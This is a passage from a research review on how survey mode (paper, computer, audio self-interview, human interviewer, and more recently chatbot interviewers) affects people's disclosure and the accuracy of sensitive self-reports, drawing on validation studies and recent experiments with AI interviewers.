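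This measure can rate a question about a rare behaviour as highly sensitive even if it offends nobody, because few people answer yes. The result may therefore partly reflect the fact that ratios are larger for rarer behaviours. Sexual abuse didn't fit the pattern. It ranked among the most sensitive topics, but the computer made much less difference than the model predicted.

Those predictions are well above the overall figure of 1.19 because they apply to particular conditions, including the year 2008, and the model's results vary greatly by year. The fitted ratio for US samples falls from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rises to 1.19 in 2005 and 1.41 in 2008. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers made surveys seem important and legitimate in the early 1990s, when they were still novel, and that this effect faded as people got used to them. The later rise may reflect the spread of web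 surveys, which people can answer alone.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Survey year explained only about 13% of the variation between samples, and the upturn depends on a curve that the researchers fitted to US surveys, the latest from 2008. Their estimate of the effect after correcting for several conditions, 1.51, also depends on the steep last stretch of that curve, so the average of 1.19 is safer to quote. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for people who now use phones for everything from banking to dating, and who may have firm views about what happens to data they type in.

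### Why other meta-analyses found almost nothing

Some other researchers who pooled comparisons of paper and computer found little or no difference. Richman and colleagues (1999) found only a negligible advantage for computers, and Dodou and de Winter (2014) concluded that social desirability is the same in offline, online and paper surveys.

However, Richman and colleagues mostly pooled scores on personality tests and social desirability scales, and Dodou and de Winter pooled scores on social desirability scales. Social desirability scales ask people whether they agree with statements so virtuous that they are true of few people, such as that they have never disliked anyone. Researchers treat a high score as a sign that people are presenting a flattering picture of themselves. Gnambs and Kaspar instead counted how many people reported behaviors such as using cocaine or carrying a weapon.

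It would be consistent for a computer to change how people answer questions about cocaine use but not questions about whether they have ever disliked someone. Admitting to having disliked people risks almost nothing, so a little extra privacy makes little difference. Part of the score on such questions also reflects self-deception, which privacy does little to change. Admitting to cocaine use, however, could have consequences, and respondents know whether they have used it.

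Tourangeau and Yan's review reports a result somewhere in between. It compared paper with computer in only ten samples, which mixed attitudes, personality and behaviour, and found a ratio of 1.08, not distinguishable from no effect. With so few samples, this is compatible with a true effect of 1.19 for behaviour.

Choosing between two chatbot replies is usually more like describing one's tastes than confessing a crime, so the near-zero results for scales may be a better guide to most preference labels than the figures for drugs and sex. The results for sensitive behaviours might be more relevant when one choice would embarrass the rater, as with replies to a sexual or racist prompt.

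### Who else is in the room

In Gnambs and Kaspar's data, the best predictor of the computer's advantage was whether people answered alone. The predicted ratio was 1.61 for people alone and 1.18 for people in groups, such as a school class. This difference in setting explained about half of the variation between studies that remained after allowing for the year. Weisband and Kiesler's earlier meta-analysis, which compared computers with other formats, also found that people disclosed more when they were alone.

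One reason may be that a neighbour can read an upright screen more easily than a sheet of paper on a desk. A pupil in a computer room can't easily cover the monitor with an arm. Gnambs and Kaspar cite two school studies that raise this possibility.

An experiment by Aquilino and colleagues (2000) seems to conflict with this. When parents or other people were present during the interview, respondents who used a paper form reported sensitive behaviour less often, but those who used a computer did not. In Gnambs and Kaspar's data, the computer was more useful when nobody else was present. The different settings probably explain this. A parent across the living room can't read a laptop that faces away, but may pick up a paper form afterwards. Classmates sit closer and can see the screen while the answer is still on it.

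Gnambs and Kaspar found no significant difference between surveys with a supervisor present and surveys without one, but the supervisor's behaviour may matter more than their presence. West and Peytcheva (2014), in *Can Interviewer Behaviors During ACASI Affect Data Quality?*, analysed 22,682 interviews from a US survey on family life, in which respondents answered the sensitive questions by ACASI. After each interview, the interviewer recorded whether she had helped with the ACASI part, could see the screen or had sat next to the respondent.

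Some interviewers helped respondents in fewer than 5% of their interviews, and others in half. When the interviewer helped, 16% of respondents reported using marijuana at least twice in the past year, compared with 21% when she didn't. The difference persisted after West and Peytcheva adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and education. Reported marijuana use was lower by a similar amount when the interviewer could see the screen, but that difference largely disappeared after the same adjustment. Simply sitting next to the respondent made no clear difference.

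Privacy doesn't explain every result. When the interviewer could see the screen, 86% of women said that their first intercourse had been consensual, compared with 92% when the interviewer couldn't. This is surprising because one would expect people to be less willing to report an assault when someone is watching. West and Peytcheva offer several guesses, including that some women wanted the interviewer's sympathy.

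These findings are observational. People who need help with a laptop may differ from people who don't, and interviewers may not admit to looking at a screen they were supposed to ignore. But the direction of the marijuana result is what one would expect if help from an interviewer reduces the privacy that ACASI is supposed to provide. A survey that nominally uses ACASI can be closer to an ordinary interview in practice.

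### Silent screens and recorded voices

Gnambs and Kaspar found that a recorded voice did not increase the computer's advantage over paper, although they had expected it to. The predicted ratio was 1.36 for surveys with audio and 1.40 for surveys without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This comparison was between separate studies, and those that use audio may differ in other ways from those that don't, for example in how well their respondents read. In experiments that tested audio directly, Tourangeau and Smith and a few later researchers found a modest benefit, but others found none. If a recorded voice makes competent readers more honest, the effect is probably small.

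The better argument for audio is that some people can't read the questions. Phoo explains that researchers working in Africa and Asia hoped the voice would help respondents with poor literacy and reduce the number of unanswered questions. Without audio, somebody has to read the questions to these respondents, usually the interviewer. West and Peytcheva mention an earlier study of CASI without audio in which interviewers completed 14% of the supposedly private interviews themselves and read the questions aloud in another 7%. Audio lets these respondents answer on their own, and any gain in candour should be close to the gain from removing an interviewer.

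Gnambs and Kaspar could hardly have detected this, because their main analysis of audio used only US samples and they acknowledge that people with low literacy were underrepresented. Their null result applies best to people who could have read the questions without audio.

One finding fits the argument for audio less well. Phillips and colleagues found that where more than 60% of respondents had secondary education, private methods, mostly ACASI, brought more reports than interviews did. If audio mainly helped people who can't read, one might expect the opposite. Perhaps respondents with little schooling were less used to computers and trusted them less, or needed more help to use them. In a study that West and Peytcheva cite, 48% of respondents asked for help during ACASI, and an interviewer who comes over to help may well see the answer on the screen.

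## Whether more admissions mean more accurate answers

In most experiments on survey modes, researchers can't check the answers. When more people report a stigmatised act on a computer than to an interviewer, researchers usually assume that the higher figure is closer to the truth. This "more is better" assumption is plausible because people have good reasons to hide such acts and few reasons to invent them. But a computer that confused people into pressing "yes" would also produce more reports, and researchers who relied on the assumption would mistake those errors for honest answers.

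For some groups, researchers assume that fewer admissions mean more accurate answers. Mensch, Hewett and Erulkar (2003), in *The reporting of sensitive behavior by adolescents*, compared survey modes among more than 6,000 unmarried Kenyans aged 15 to 21. They expected girls to understate their sexual experience to an interviewer and boys to exaggerate it. They may well be right, but comparing modes alone can't show it. That requires a validation study, which compares the answers with records, a laboratory test or some other outside measure.

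### Grades checked against university records

*Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) surveyed recent graduates of the University of Maryland about their studies. The researchers randomly assigned each graduate to a human telephone interviewer (CATI), an automated telephone interview (IVR) or a web questionnaire. The questions covered both things a graduate might be proud of and things a graduate might prefer to forget, such as poor grades. The researchers then compared the answers with the university's records.

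Graduates who answered on the web reported more sensitive information than those who spoke to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. Those who used the automated telephone system fell between the two groups. So in this survey, more admissions did mean more accurate answers. Records are especially useful for checking answers because they can show both when a graduate hides a bad grade and when a graduate reports one by mistake.

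Whether graduates found a question sensitive depended partly on the survey mode and partly on their own record. This supports Yan's distinction between questions that are sensitive to ask and those that are sensitive to answer.

However, the survey first contacted every graduate by telephone. Those assigned to a human interviewer could carry on talking, but the others had to switch to the automated system or a website, and some dropped out on the way. In *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection* (2011), Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau separated measurement error (people giving wrong answers) from nonresponse error (differences between the people who answer and those who don't). The switch caused fairly large errors, which for some questions cancelled out the gain in accuracy from self-administration.

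An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 out of 100 graduates failed a course. All 100 stay on the line with a human interviewer, but 30% of those who failed deny it, so the estimate is 14%. On the web, 8 of the 20 who failed and 16 of the other 80 never reach the website. That leaves 76 people, 12 of whom failed. Only 15% of those 12 deny it, so about 10 admit it and the estimate is 13.4%. The web answers are more honest, but the estimate is slightly further from the true 20%.

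In the Maryland data, wrong answers tended to be a larger problem than dropout for undesirable characteristics, but a smaller one for desirable or neutral characteristics. Self-administration is therefore most useful when a question is embarrassing. For a neutral question, making people change modes halfway may add more error through dropout than it removes by reducing wrong answers.

The Maryland results are good evidence about how educated adults report mildly embarrassing facts, such as a poor grade. Health researchers adopted ACASI for riskier questions, including some where an admission could lead to arrest. Their respondents also often have less schooling than the recent graduates in the Maryland study and may be more likely to struggle with a web form.

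### Sex and smoking checked against laboratory tests

There are no official records of people's sex lives, so researchers check answers against biomarkers, which are biological traces such as an infection or a protein found in semen. Most of these tests can catch false denials of sex but not false admissions. If a woman says she has not had sex for a week and a test finds semen from the past two days, her answer is almost certainly wrong. If she says she had sex yesterday and the test finds nothing, her answer could still be true, because she may have used a condom.

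Minnis, Steiner and colleagues (2009), in *Biomarker validation of reports of recent sexual activity*, randomly assigned 910 Zimbabwean women to ACASI or a face-to-face interview and tested them for a semen protein. Of the 196 women who tested positive, 12.5% of the ACASI group (13 women) said they had not had sex in the previous two days, compared with 10.9% of the face-to-face group (10 women). With numbers this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction. Another 71 of the 196 said they had used a condom every time, again with no clear difference between the modes. Some of those condoms may have broken or slipped, but only 52% of the women who tested positive reported unprotected sex, which makes self-reports a poor guide in both modes.

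Phoo found five comparisons of this kind, from three African studies. Three of the comparisons showed no significant difference between ACASI and face-to-face interviews, one favoured ACASI and one favoured the interviewer.

The result in favour of ACASI comes from the South African study in which women's odds of reporting more than one partner were 6.4 times as high by ACASI. Those women also took a test for semen. With ACASI, the odds of a false denial of recent sex were 0.8 times those in a face-to-face interview (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), a modest improvement at best. Admitting to several partners is probably harder than admitting to recent sex, so ACASI could have helped much more with the first question. But researchers could check only the answers about recent sex, and those hardly improved, so the sixfold increase in the odds of reporting several partners is weak evidence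 of a comparable gain in accuracy.

The result in favour of the interviewer comes from *Using biomarkers to assess the validity of sexual behavior reporting* (Kelly, Hewett and colleagues, 2014), which studied 1,020 women aged 18 to 24 in Kampala, Uganda. ACASI produced more admissions on some key questions. But among women whose test had found semen, those who used ACASI were more likely to deny recent unprotected sex than those questioned by an interviewer. ACASI can evidently increase admissions on one question while making answers to another less accurate.

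The social reference theory suggests one reason why ACASI did so little to improve the reporting of condom use. The South African women were taking part in a trial of a microbicide, a product meant to prevent infection, and staff had repeatedly counselled women in such trials to use condoms. A woman who had ignored the advice may have worried about the staff who would read her answers later, since headphones and a private screen don't hide answers from them. Boering, Seeley and colleagues (2023) tested young women at high risk of HIV in Kampala for male DNA in *A Comparison of Self-reported Condomless Sex and Yc-DNA Biomarker Data*, and again found significant underreporting of sex without a condom.

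Infections are less direct evidence, since most sexually active people don't have one. But if researchers assign people to modes at random, infection should be about equally common in each group. Reported risk should then predict infection better in the group that answers more accurately.

Hewett and colleagues (2008) compared ACASI with interviewer-led questioning among 818 women in São Paulo, Brazil, who were 18 to 40 years old and able to read. Women who used ACASI reported more risky behaviour, with 33% reporting anal sex, compared with 24% of those who spoke to an interviewer. Their reports were also more strongly associated with sexually transmitted infections, and infected women seemed especially likely to understate their risk to an interviewer. This is some of the best evidence that ACASI can make answers about sex more accurate as well as increase admissions.

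A similar experiment in Malawi gave the opposite result. Mensch, Hewett and colleagues (2008), in *Sexual behavior and STI/HIV status among adolescents in rural Malawi*, randomly assigned unmarried women aged 15 to 21 to ACASI or a face-to-face interview and tested them for HIV and three other infections. Women interviewed face to face were more likely to report ever having had sex, or having had sex with a boyfriend, while those using ACASI were more likely to report other kinds of partners and multiple partners. Reported behaviour was more strongly associated with infection in the face-to-face group, although some women in both groups tested positive after saying they had never had sex.

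The Malawian women also gave more consistent answers if they had first spoken to an interviewer, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy. The second interview, with a nurse, was face to face for everyone, so a woman who had hidden a partner from the interviewer could hide him from the nurse too, and her answers would match.

It isn't clear why the results from Brazil and Malawi differ. The Brazilian women were older, had an average of nine years of schooling and answered in a city clinic, so they may have found the computer easier to use and to trust.

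Reports of smoking are easier to check, because nicotine leaves traces in urine. In a Thai experiment that Mensch and colleagues describe, van Griensven and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned more than 1,200 students aged 15 to 21 to ACASI, a palmtop computer, a paper form or an interviewer. Students' answers about tobacco matched their urine tests better with either kind of computer than with an interviewer. So at least some adolescents answer more accurately on a computer than to an interviewer.

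### How a few false answers can look like honesty

The earlier arithmetic about marijuana assumed that no non-user claimed to have used it. Without that assumption, the share of people who report a behaviour is

p = π*(1 − d) + (1 − π*)f

where π* is the true share, d is the share of true cases who deny it, and f is the share of everyone else who say yes by mistake or as a joke. The first term counts true admissions and the second counts false ones. When a behaviour is rare, nearly everybody belongs to the second group, so even a tiny f matters.

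Suppose that 1% of boys have injected drugs and half of them deny it. If no other boys say yes, the estimate is 0.5%. If 1% of the boys who have never injected drugs falsely say yes, the estimate rises to 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0149, or about 1.5%. Reported drug injection has roughly tripled although no boy has become more honest, and about two thirds of the boys who say yes have never injected drugs.

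The same false answers hardly affect a common behaviour:

| True prevalence | Estimate if half deny it and f = 0 | Estimate if half deny it and f = 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 1.1 |

The best-known ACASI results concern behaviours near the top of this table. Turner and colleagues found that boys reported injecting drugs and sex with another male at least three times as often by ACASI as on paper. If greater honesty explains the whole of a threefold increase, at least two thirds of the boys who had done these things must have denied it on paper. That is quite believable for sex between boys in 1995. But the ratio could look much the same if about one boy in a hundred gave a false "yes" on the computer that he would not have given on paper. Stray marks and joke answers occur on paper forms too, and it isn't known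 whether they were more common on the computer. A threefold ratio is therefore much weaker evidence of greater honesty for a rare behaviour than for a common one.

*Social desirability bias in sexual behavior reporting* (Kelly, Soler-Hampejsek and colleagues, 2013) gives a smaller example from Malawi, based on interviews with 311 people aged 16 to 18. A small proportion of the girls reported by ACASI that they had had sex with a relative or teacher, while none told an interviewer so. Each girl was almost 1% of the sample of about 116 girls. Those who reported this may have been victims of abuse who could tell only a machine, and it would be wrong to dismiss their reports, but a few slips on the keypad would have produced the same figures.

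Repeating a question gives a rough estimate of how common such slips are. In São Paulo, all the women answered again by ACASI six weeks later. Of those who had first spoken to an interviewer, 9% changed their answer from "no" to "yes" on whether anyone had ever forced them to have sex, compared with 3% of those who had used ACASI both times. Random mistakes and real assaults during the six weeks should affect both groups about equally, so they can account for around 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 6 probably came from women who had not wanted to tell an interviewer. However, this comparison can't detect people who misunderstand a question the same way twice.

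### Contradictions, misunderstandings and jokes

In the Kenyan experiment, girls in the district of Nyeri were unexpectedly less likely to tell the ACASI computer that they had ever had sex than to tell an interviewer. The researchers then changed the questionnaire for a second district, Kisumu, so that all respondents were asked about particular kinds of partner and about forced sex, even if they had said they had never had sex.

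Hewett, Mensch and Erulkar (2004), in *Consistency in the reporting of sexual behaviour by adolescent girls in Kenya*, compared the Kisumu girls' answers. Of 181 girls who told an interviewer that they had never had sex, three contradicted themselves later. Of 174 girls who told the computer the same thing, 83 did. On the first question alone, 48% of the face-to-face group and 43% of the ACASI group reported sexual experience. If any later "yes" also counts, the figures are 49% and 68%.

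Hewett and colleagues argued that the face-to-face answers were suspiciously consistent. A girl who has told an interviewer that she is a virgin would find it hard to mention a boyfriend later in the same interview. The face-to-face group also reported far less forced sex and fewer kinds of partner, which fits this explanation.

Mistakes could explain part of the difference too, because each extra question is another chance to press the wrong key. Suppose a girl who has never had sex answers eight further questions, with an independent 3% chance of a false "yes" on each. The chance that she says yes at least once is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22%. The error rate would have to be about 8% per question to produce the 48% who contradicted themselves, which seems high for mistakes alone. The true prevalence is probably below 68%, but it is hard to say how far below.

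The computers themselves probably caused some errors. Phoo mentions that some participants in the Kenyan study were superstitious about them, especially when the machine seemed to talk. A program can ask people to re-enter an answer that conflicts with an earlier one, as interviewers often do without being told to. But a girl who has finally admitted something may take the prompt as a chance to withdraw it.

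Respondents also contradict themselves when no computer is involved. *A bit more truthful* (Plummer, Ross and colleagues, 2004) compared Tanzanian adolescents' answers in a face-to-face interview with their answers on a questionnaire they filled in themselves with assistance. Of those who reported sexual activity, 38% of males and 59% of females did so in only one of the two. Among adolescents whose biological tests showed they had had sex, only 58% of males and 29% of females reported it both times.

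A study of sex workers in Mombasa, Kenya, suggests that a misunderstanding can produce a very large mode effect. *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* (van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues, 2009) compared the same people's answers by ACASI and face to face. By ACASI, 49.3% of the women said that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% face to face. The higher figure may be less accurate, contrary to the "more is better" assumption, because these women earned money from sex and many may have thought the question was whether anyone had paid them. An interviewer could have corrected that misunderstanding. The paper also suggests that where health care is scarce, people may overstate their risk to get care through a study.

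Teenagers sometimes give false answers for fun. Fan and colleagues (2006) compared the Add Health questionnaires that students filled in at school with later interviews at home. At school, 253 students said they used an artificial limb, and nearly all turned out to be joking. About a fifth of the students who said they were adopted were not, according to their parents. The students who falsely said they were adopted tended to report more problem behaviour, which made adopted teenagers look more troubled than they were.

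The school questionnaires were on paper, so this doesn't show that computers encourage jokes. It does show a drawback of privacy. A teenager who would be embarrassed to admit a real drug habit to an interviewer would also be embarrassed to claim a wooden leg, and privacy reduces both kinds of embarrassment. Jokers are few, but they can easily outnumber the people who belong in a rare category. Researchers can reasonably discard the answers of a respondent who reports heroin use, an artificial limb and a dozen children, but a joker who claims only one unusual thing is much harder to spot.

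### Which answers have an outside check behind them

The case for self-administration is strongest when literate people answer factual questions about ordinary embarrassments. University records support it for questions about graduates' grades, and urine tests support it for questions about Thai students' smoking. The best support for using it to ask about riskier sexual behaviour comes from data on adult women in São Paulo.

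ACASI has no established advantage for reports of recent sex or condom use among women in southern and eastern Africa. For unmarried girls in rural Malawi, the test results are more consistent with answers given to an interviewer than with those given through ACASI. A higher ACASI figure from a similar group may still be more accurate, but researchers would need a biological test, or at least a repeated question, before relying on it.

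The large increases that Turner and colleagues found have the least direct support, because no laboratory test can show whether a boy has ever had sex with another boy. The main reason to believe the ACASI figures is that boys in 1995 had a strong motive to hide such sex. The same motive makes it likely that many still denied it to the computer.

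## Chatbots and virtual humans as interviewers

In most survey experiments, the computer showed fixed questions one at a time and respondents answered by pressing a key, so they had little to react to. An AI interviewer often replies with thanks or a compliment, and some automated interviewers have a voice or an animated face. If people treat such a machine as a person, it could bring back some of the social pressure that self-administration removed.

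### Politeness towards computers

A teacher who asks "How was my class?" usually gets a kinder answer than a third party would. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people are this polite to computers too. A computer tutored participants, tested them and rated its own performance favourably. Participants then rated that performance on the same computer, on another identical computer, or on paper.

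People who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, and their ratings were more alike. A second study, in which the computers spoke, found the same result. Participants insisted they weren't being polite. But each study had only 30 participants, or about ten per group. With groups that small, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large for an effect of politeness. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

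These experiments became standard evidence for the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reported the first direct attempt to replicate the politeness study and found no effect. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. That may be right, but a fluke in the original study would also explain the result.

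Language models are still fairly new, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will respond to them socially, partly because they give richer social cues than desktop computers do. A little evidence supports this. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that human-like wording still made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

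Participants in the original studies were rating the computer itself. Someone could be polite about a computer's teaching and still tell it about their marijuana use. So even if the politeness is real, the finding applies most directly to questions about the AI, such as a satisfaction rating at the end of an interview or a rater's judgment of a chatbot.

### Computers that talk about themselves

People who hear something personal often offer something personal in return. In *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), a computer presented facts about itself before asking personal questions. For example, it might state that it was rarely used to its full potential, then ask about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. People were more likely to reveal intimate information after these statements, and when the questions moved gradually from casual to intimate. A second experiment suggested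 that these exchanges can also affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

Reciprocity doesn't always produce more intimate answers. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Joinson (2001) randomly assigned participants in an online study to read either personal information about the experimenter or none before answering six open questions. Those who read the information wrote more about themselves, but their answers were not significantly more revealing.

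A chatty interviewer may also make people want to look good. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in their review of AI voice interviewers, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, that Rhim and colleagues (2022) found more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias with more conversational chatbots. The two results are compatible, since a person who warms to the interviewer may say more about themselves and make more of it flattering.

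Long before language models, survey researchers worried that human-like cues in a survey program could bring back social desirability effects, a possibility Tourangeau (2001) discussed. According to *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, Sproull and colleagues found higher social desirability scores with a human-like interface than with a text-based one, but other researchers found little support for this effect in social surveys.

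### Who people think is listening

A virtual human is an animated character that talks with people on a screen. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, used one to conduct health-screening interviews. They told some participants that the character was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Separately, they varied whether a person really was controlling it. This let them distinguish the effect of believing a human is involved from the effect of a skilled human choosing the responses.

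Participants who thought the character was automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and did less impression management. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The social reference theory would predict these results.

Nobody checked whether the more willing participants were also more truthful. Everyone talked to the same kind of character, so the experiment doesn't show that a virtual human gets more honest answers than a plain form. Being told that a hidden person is operating a cartoon face may also be more unsettling than an ordinary interview, which would make automation look better than it is.

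Other experiments also found that people treat humans and machines differently. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants deferred to an interviewer more, and tried harder to engage or appease it, when they thought it was human. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* also challenged the idea that people treat the two alike in typed conversation. People may well be somewhat polite to a computer and considerably more polite to a person. If so, an AI interviewer would create less social pressure than a human interviewer but more than a silent form.

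### Longer answers

Most studies of language models as interviewers have examined whether their follow-up questions produce more material. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (*Can AI interview?*, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a chat interview with either a human or a small language model. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window, with the humans typing from an adjacent room, and students knew which kind they had. The interview covered a time students had needed academic help and got it, and a time they had needed help but hadn't asked.

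The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, while the human interviewers asked 14, largely because the AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. Students wrote more in total for the AI (3,244 characters, compared with 1,968) but less per answer (112 characters, compared with 150), though the difference per answer could be due to chance. Their answers were about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

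Each part of the interview began by asking whether the student had struggled without asking anyone for help. This is mildly embarrassing to admit, so the answers could have been used to test disclosure. But Guven and colleagues compared the length, speed, specificity and relevance of the interviews, not how many students said yes.

One of their results does bear on candour. The chat window had a skip button, and 5 of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used it, 22 times in all. None of the 21 students interviewed by a human did. Refusing to answer a machine may feel less rude, or the students may have got tired of its follow-up questions. A skipped question is better than a lie because researchers can see that the answer is missing, but it is a loss if the student would otherwise have told the truth.

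Longer answers don't always contain more ideas. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025; published in *Survey Research Methods* in August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in which a chatbot asked some respondents to elaborate on their written answers. These respondents gave more specific answers and explained their opinions more often, but the words they added were no more distinctive than other people's. Their interviews took an average of 6 minutes instead of 3, they were slightly less satisfied, and their dropout rate at the first question was 2 to 3 percentage points higher.

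Speaking produces even more words. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which people answered an AI by voice, by text or by whichever they preferred. Spoken answers contained 236% more words than typed ones but only 28% more thematic codes, the labels researchers give to the ideas in an answer. People rated their own willingness to open up about equally in every group, but 55% preferred typing, for comfort and privacy.

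That preference makes sense, because anyone in earshot can hear a spoken answer. ACASI avoided this problem by letting people answer silently, but an AI that talks on the phone brings it back. The best evidence that this affects disclosure predates today's language models. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer by text or voice, with a human or an automated interviewer. People disclosed more sensitive information by text than by voice with both kinds of interviewer.

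### Agreeing with the chatbot

A fixed questionnaire can't detect a misunderstanding like the probable one in Mombasa about who had paid whom for sex. An AI interviewer could ask respondents what they meant, but they may simply agree with its interpretation of their answers.

Barari and colleagues tested this with another third of their respondents. The chatbot read each person's answer, chose a category for it, such as inflation, and asked whether that was right. Human coders later categorised a sample of these answers.

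| Question | Chatbot's categories that respondents accepted | Chatbot's categories that most coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Reason for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Preferred news source | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Main occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. If the coders correctly identified people's reasons for their view of the economy, a third of the chatbot's categories were wrong, and respondents accepted nearly 90% of those.

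Coders decided that no category fitted 10% to 40% of the answers, but respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time. Respondents know what they meant and coders have only the words on the page, but the gap looks more like agreeableness than self-knowledge. It may also be laziness, since people who rejected the chatbot's category had to choose another one. People say yes too easily to human interviewers and paper forms as well. The experiment shows that people agree with chatbots, but it cannot show whether chatbots make people more agreeable, because it had no group in which a human or a form suggested the categories.

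An AI interviewer can also hint at a preferred answer. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a version of GPT-4o interview 15 students aloud about AI. After one student listed some uses of AI at work, the bot replied that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", and only then asked about downsides. A good human interviewer would keep such opinions to herself. According to the social reference theory, the remark gives the respondent a clue to the preferred answer, which is a particular concern for large projects that use AI to interview people about AI.

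Prompting alone may not prevent this in a chatbot, whereas a CASI program asks exactly what its designers wrote. The AI's instructions were to ask one question at a time, but 66 of the 230 turns in which it asked anything contained two or more questions, and students often answered only the first.

### Feeling comfortable

Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, tested an AI interviewer built by VKL Research, a company where some of them work. In April 2025 it called 104 members of an American survey panel, and 70 picked up. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction, which explained that they were talking to an AI, and 30 finished the survey. Some questions were about sensitive topics such as personal finances, crime and violence. But the study did not compare the answers with those given to a human interviewer, so its results cover only completion and how people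 felt about the call.

At the end of the survey the AI asked people to rate the experience, and 86% of those who finished gave a neutral or positive rating. Nass, Moon and Carney found that people were polite in this situation. A human interviewer later asked 24 people about the experience. The ratings given to the AI had been about the same for the long survey (123 questions) as for the short one (46 questions), but people told the human that they had liked the short one much better. Perhaps they had been too polite to complain to the AI about the long survey's length. However, the difference might also be because the follow-up reached a slightly different mix of people, including some who had given up partway.

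In the follow-up, six people said they were more comfortable with the AI than with a human, and most said they were at least equally comfortable with it. They said this to a human, so politeness may have lowered the figure. But those who most disliked talking to an AI had probably hung up at the start, which would have raised it.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 5 of the 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. But one said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." Without a human listener, people may be less afraid of saying something embarrassing but also less willing to make an effort. Leybzon and colleagues suspected something similar when a couple of people gave the AI the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them in full.

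People's reports of their own openness can also differ from their behavior. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* compared several online interview formats, using topics that included death. The range of topics people brought up did not differ between formats, although some participants said the format had affected how much they disclosed.

### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either a language-model interviewer or an alternative (a human interviewer or a plain form) and compared how many in each group admitted something sensitive. The four main studies from 2025 and 2026 measured other things.

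| Study | What it compared | Sensitive admissions | Accuracy | Length or detail | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leybzon and colleagues | Long and short AI phone surveys | No | No | No | Yes |
| Barari and colleagues | Chatbot questions and ordinary web questions | No | Only of the chatbot's categories | Yes | Yes |
| Guven and colleagues | AI and human interviewers, both by chat | No, only skipped questions | No | Yes | No |
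| Valli | Spoken and typed answers to an AI | Only self-rated willingness | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers in this field mostly judge an interviewer by how much useful material it collects and how pleasant it is. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways for a chatbot to follow up on answers, and scored the replies for informativeness, relevance, specificity and clarity. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers on 450 people. Its measures included the amount of relevant material, the number of leading questions and how comfortable people felt. An AI interviewer could score well on all of these measures even if people lied to it.

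The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau surveyed Maryland graduates and checked their answers against university records. Researchers could repeat that survey and add a group that talks to a chatbot. They could also tell half of that group that a person will read the conversation, to test whether the advantage depends on people believing that nobody will read it.

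### Transcripts and the companies that keep them

Unlike a ticked box, a chat transcript records a person's wording and anything they mention besides the answer, which may be enough to identify them. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about their use of AI in job interviews, including use they had hidden. The transcripts contained names, employers, places and dates.

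Some participants could edit their transcript freely afterwards. As a group, they increased the number of identifying details by 2.6%, because some people added details. Others also saw AI suggestions for replacing each detail with something vaguer, and they cut the number by 41.2%. Yet participants reported a similar sense of control over their privacy with or without the suggestions.

Li and colleagues interpret the results as confirming that people overshare with chatbots. Their experiment can't show that the chatbot was the cause, because no participants were interviewed by a human or filled in a plain form. Some questions also asked directly about people's education and jobs, which naturally brought out identifying details.

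People may be less candid when they remember that the transcript will be kept. Schober and colleagues pointed out that texting can feel more private than speaking, but that people might worry that others will later find the messages on their phone, on a linked computer or in the provider's database. Texting also gives them more time to compose an evasive answer.

Guven and colleagues ran their language model on their own server, partly because using a commercial model would mean sending the interviews to another company. Using their own server improves privacy, but it improves honesty only if respondents know about it and believe it. One student in Zhang and colleagues' study was uneasy about a system "monitoring every single piece of information", although the student was guessing about how it worked.

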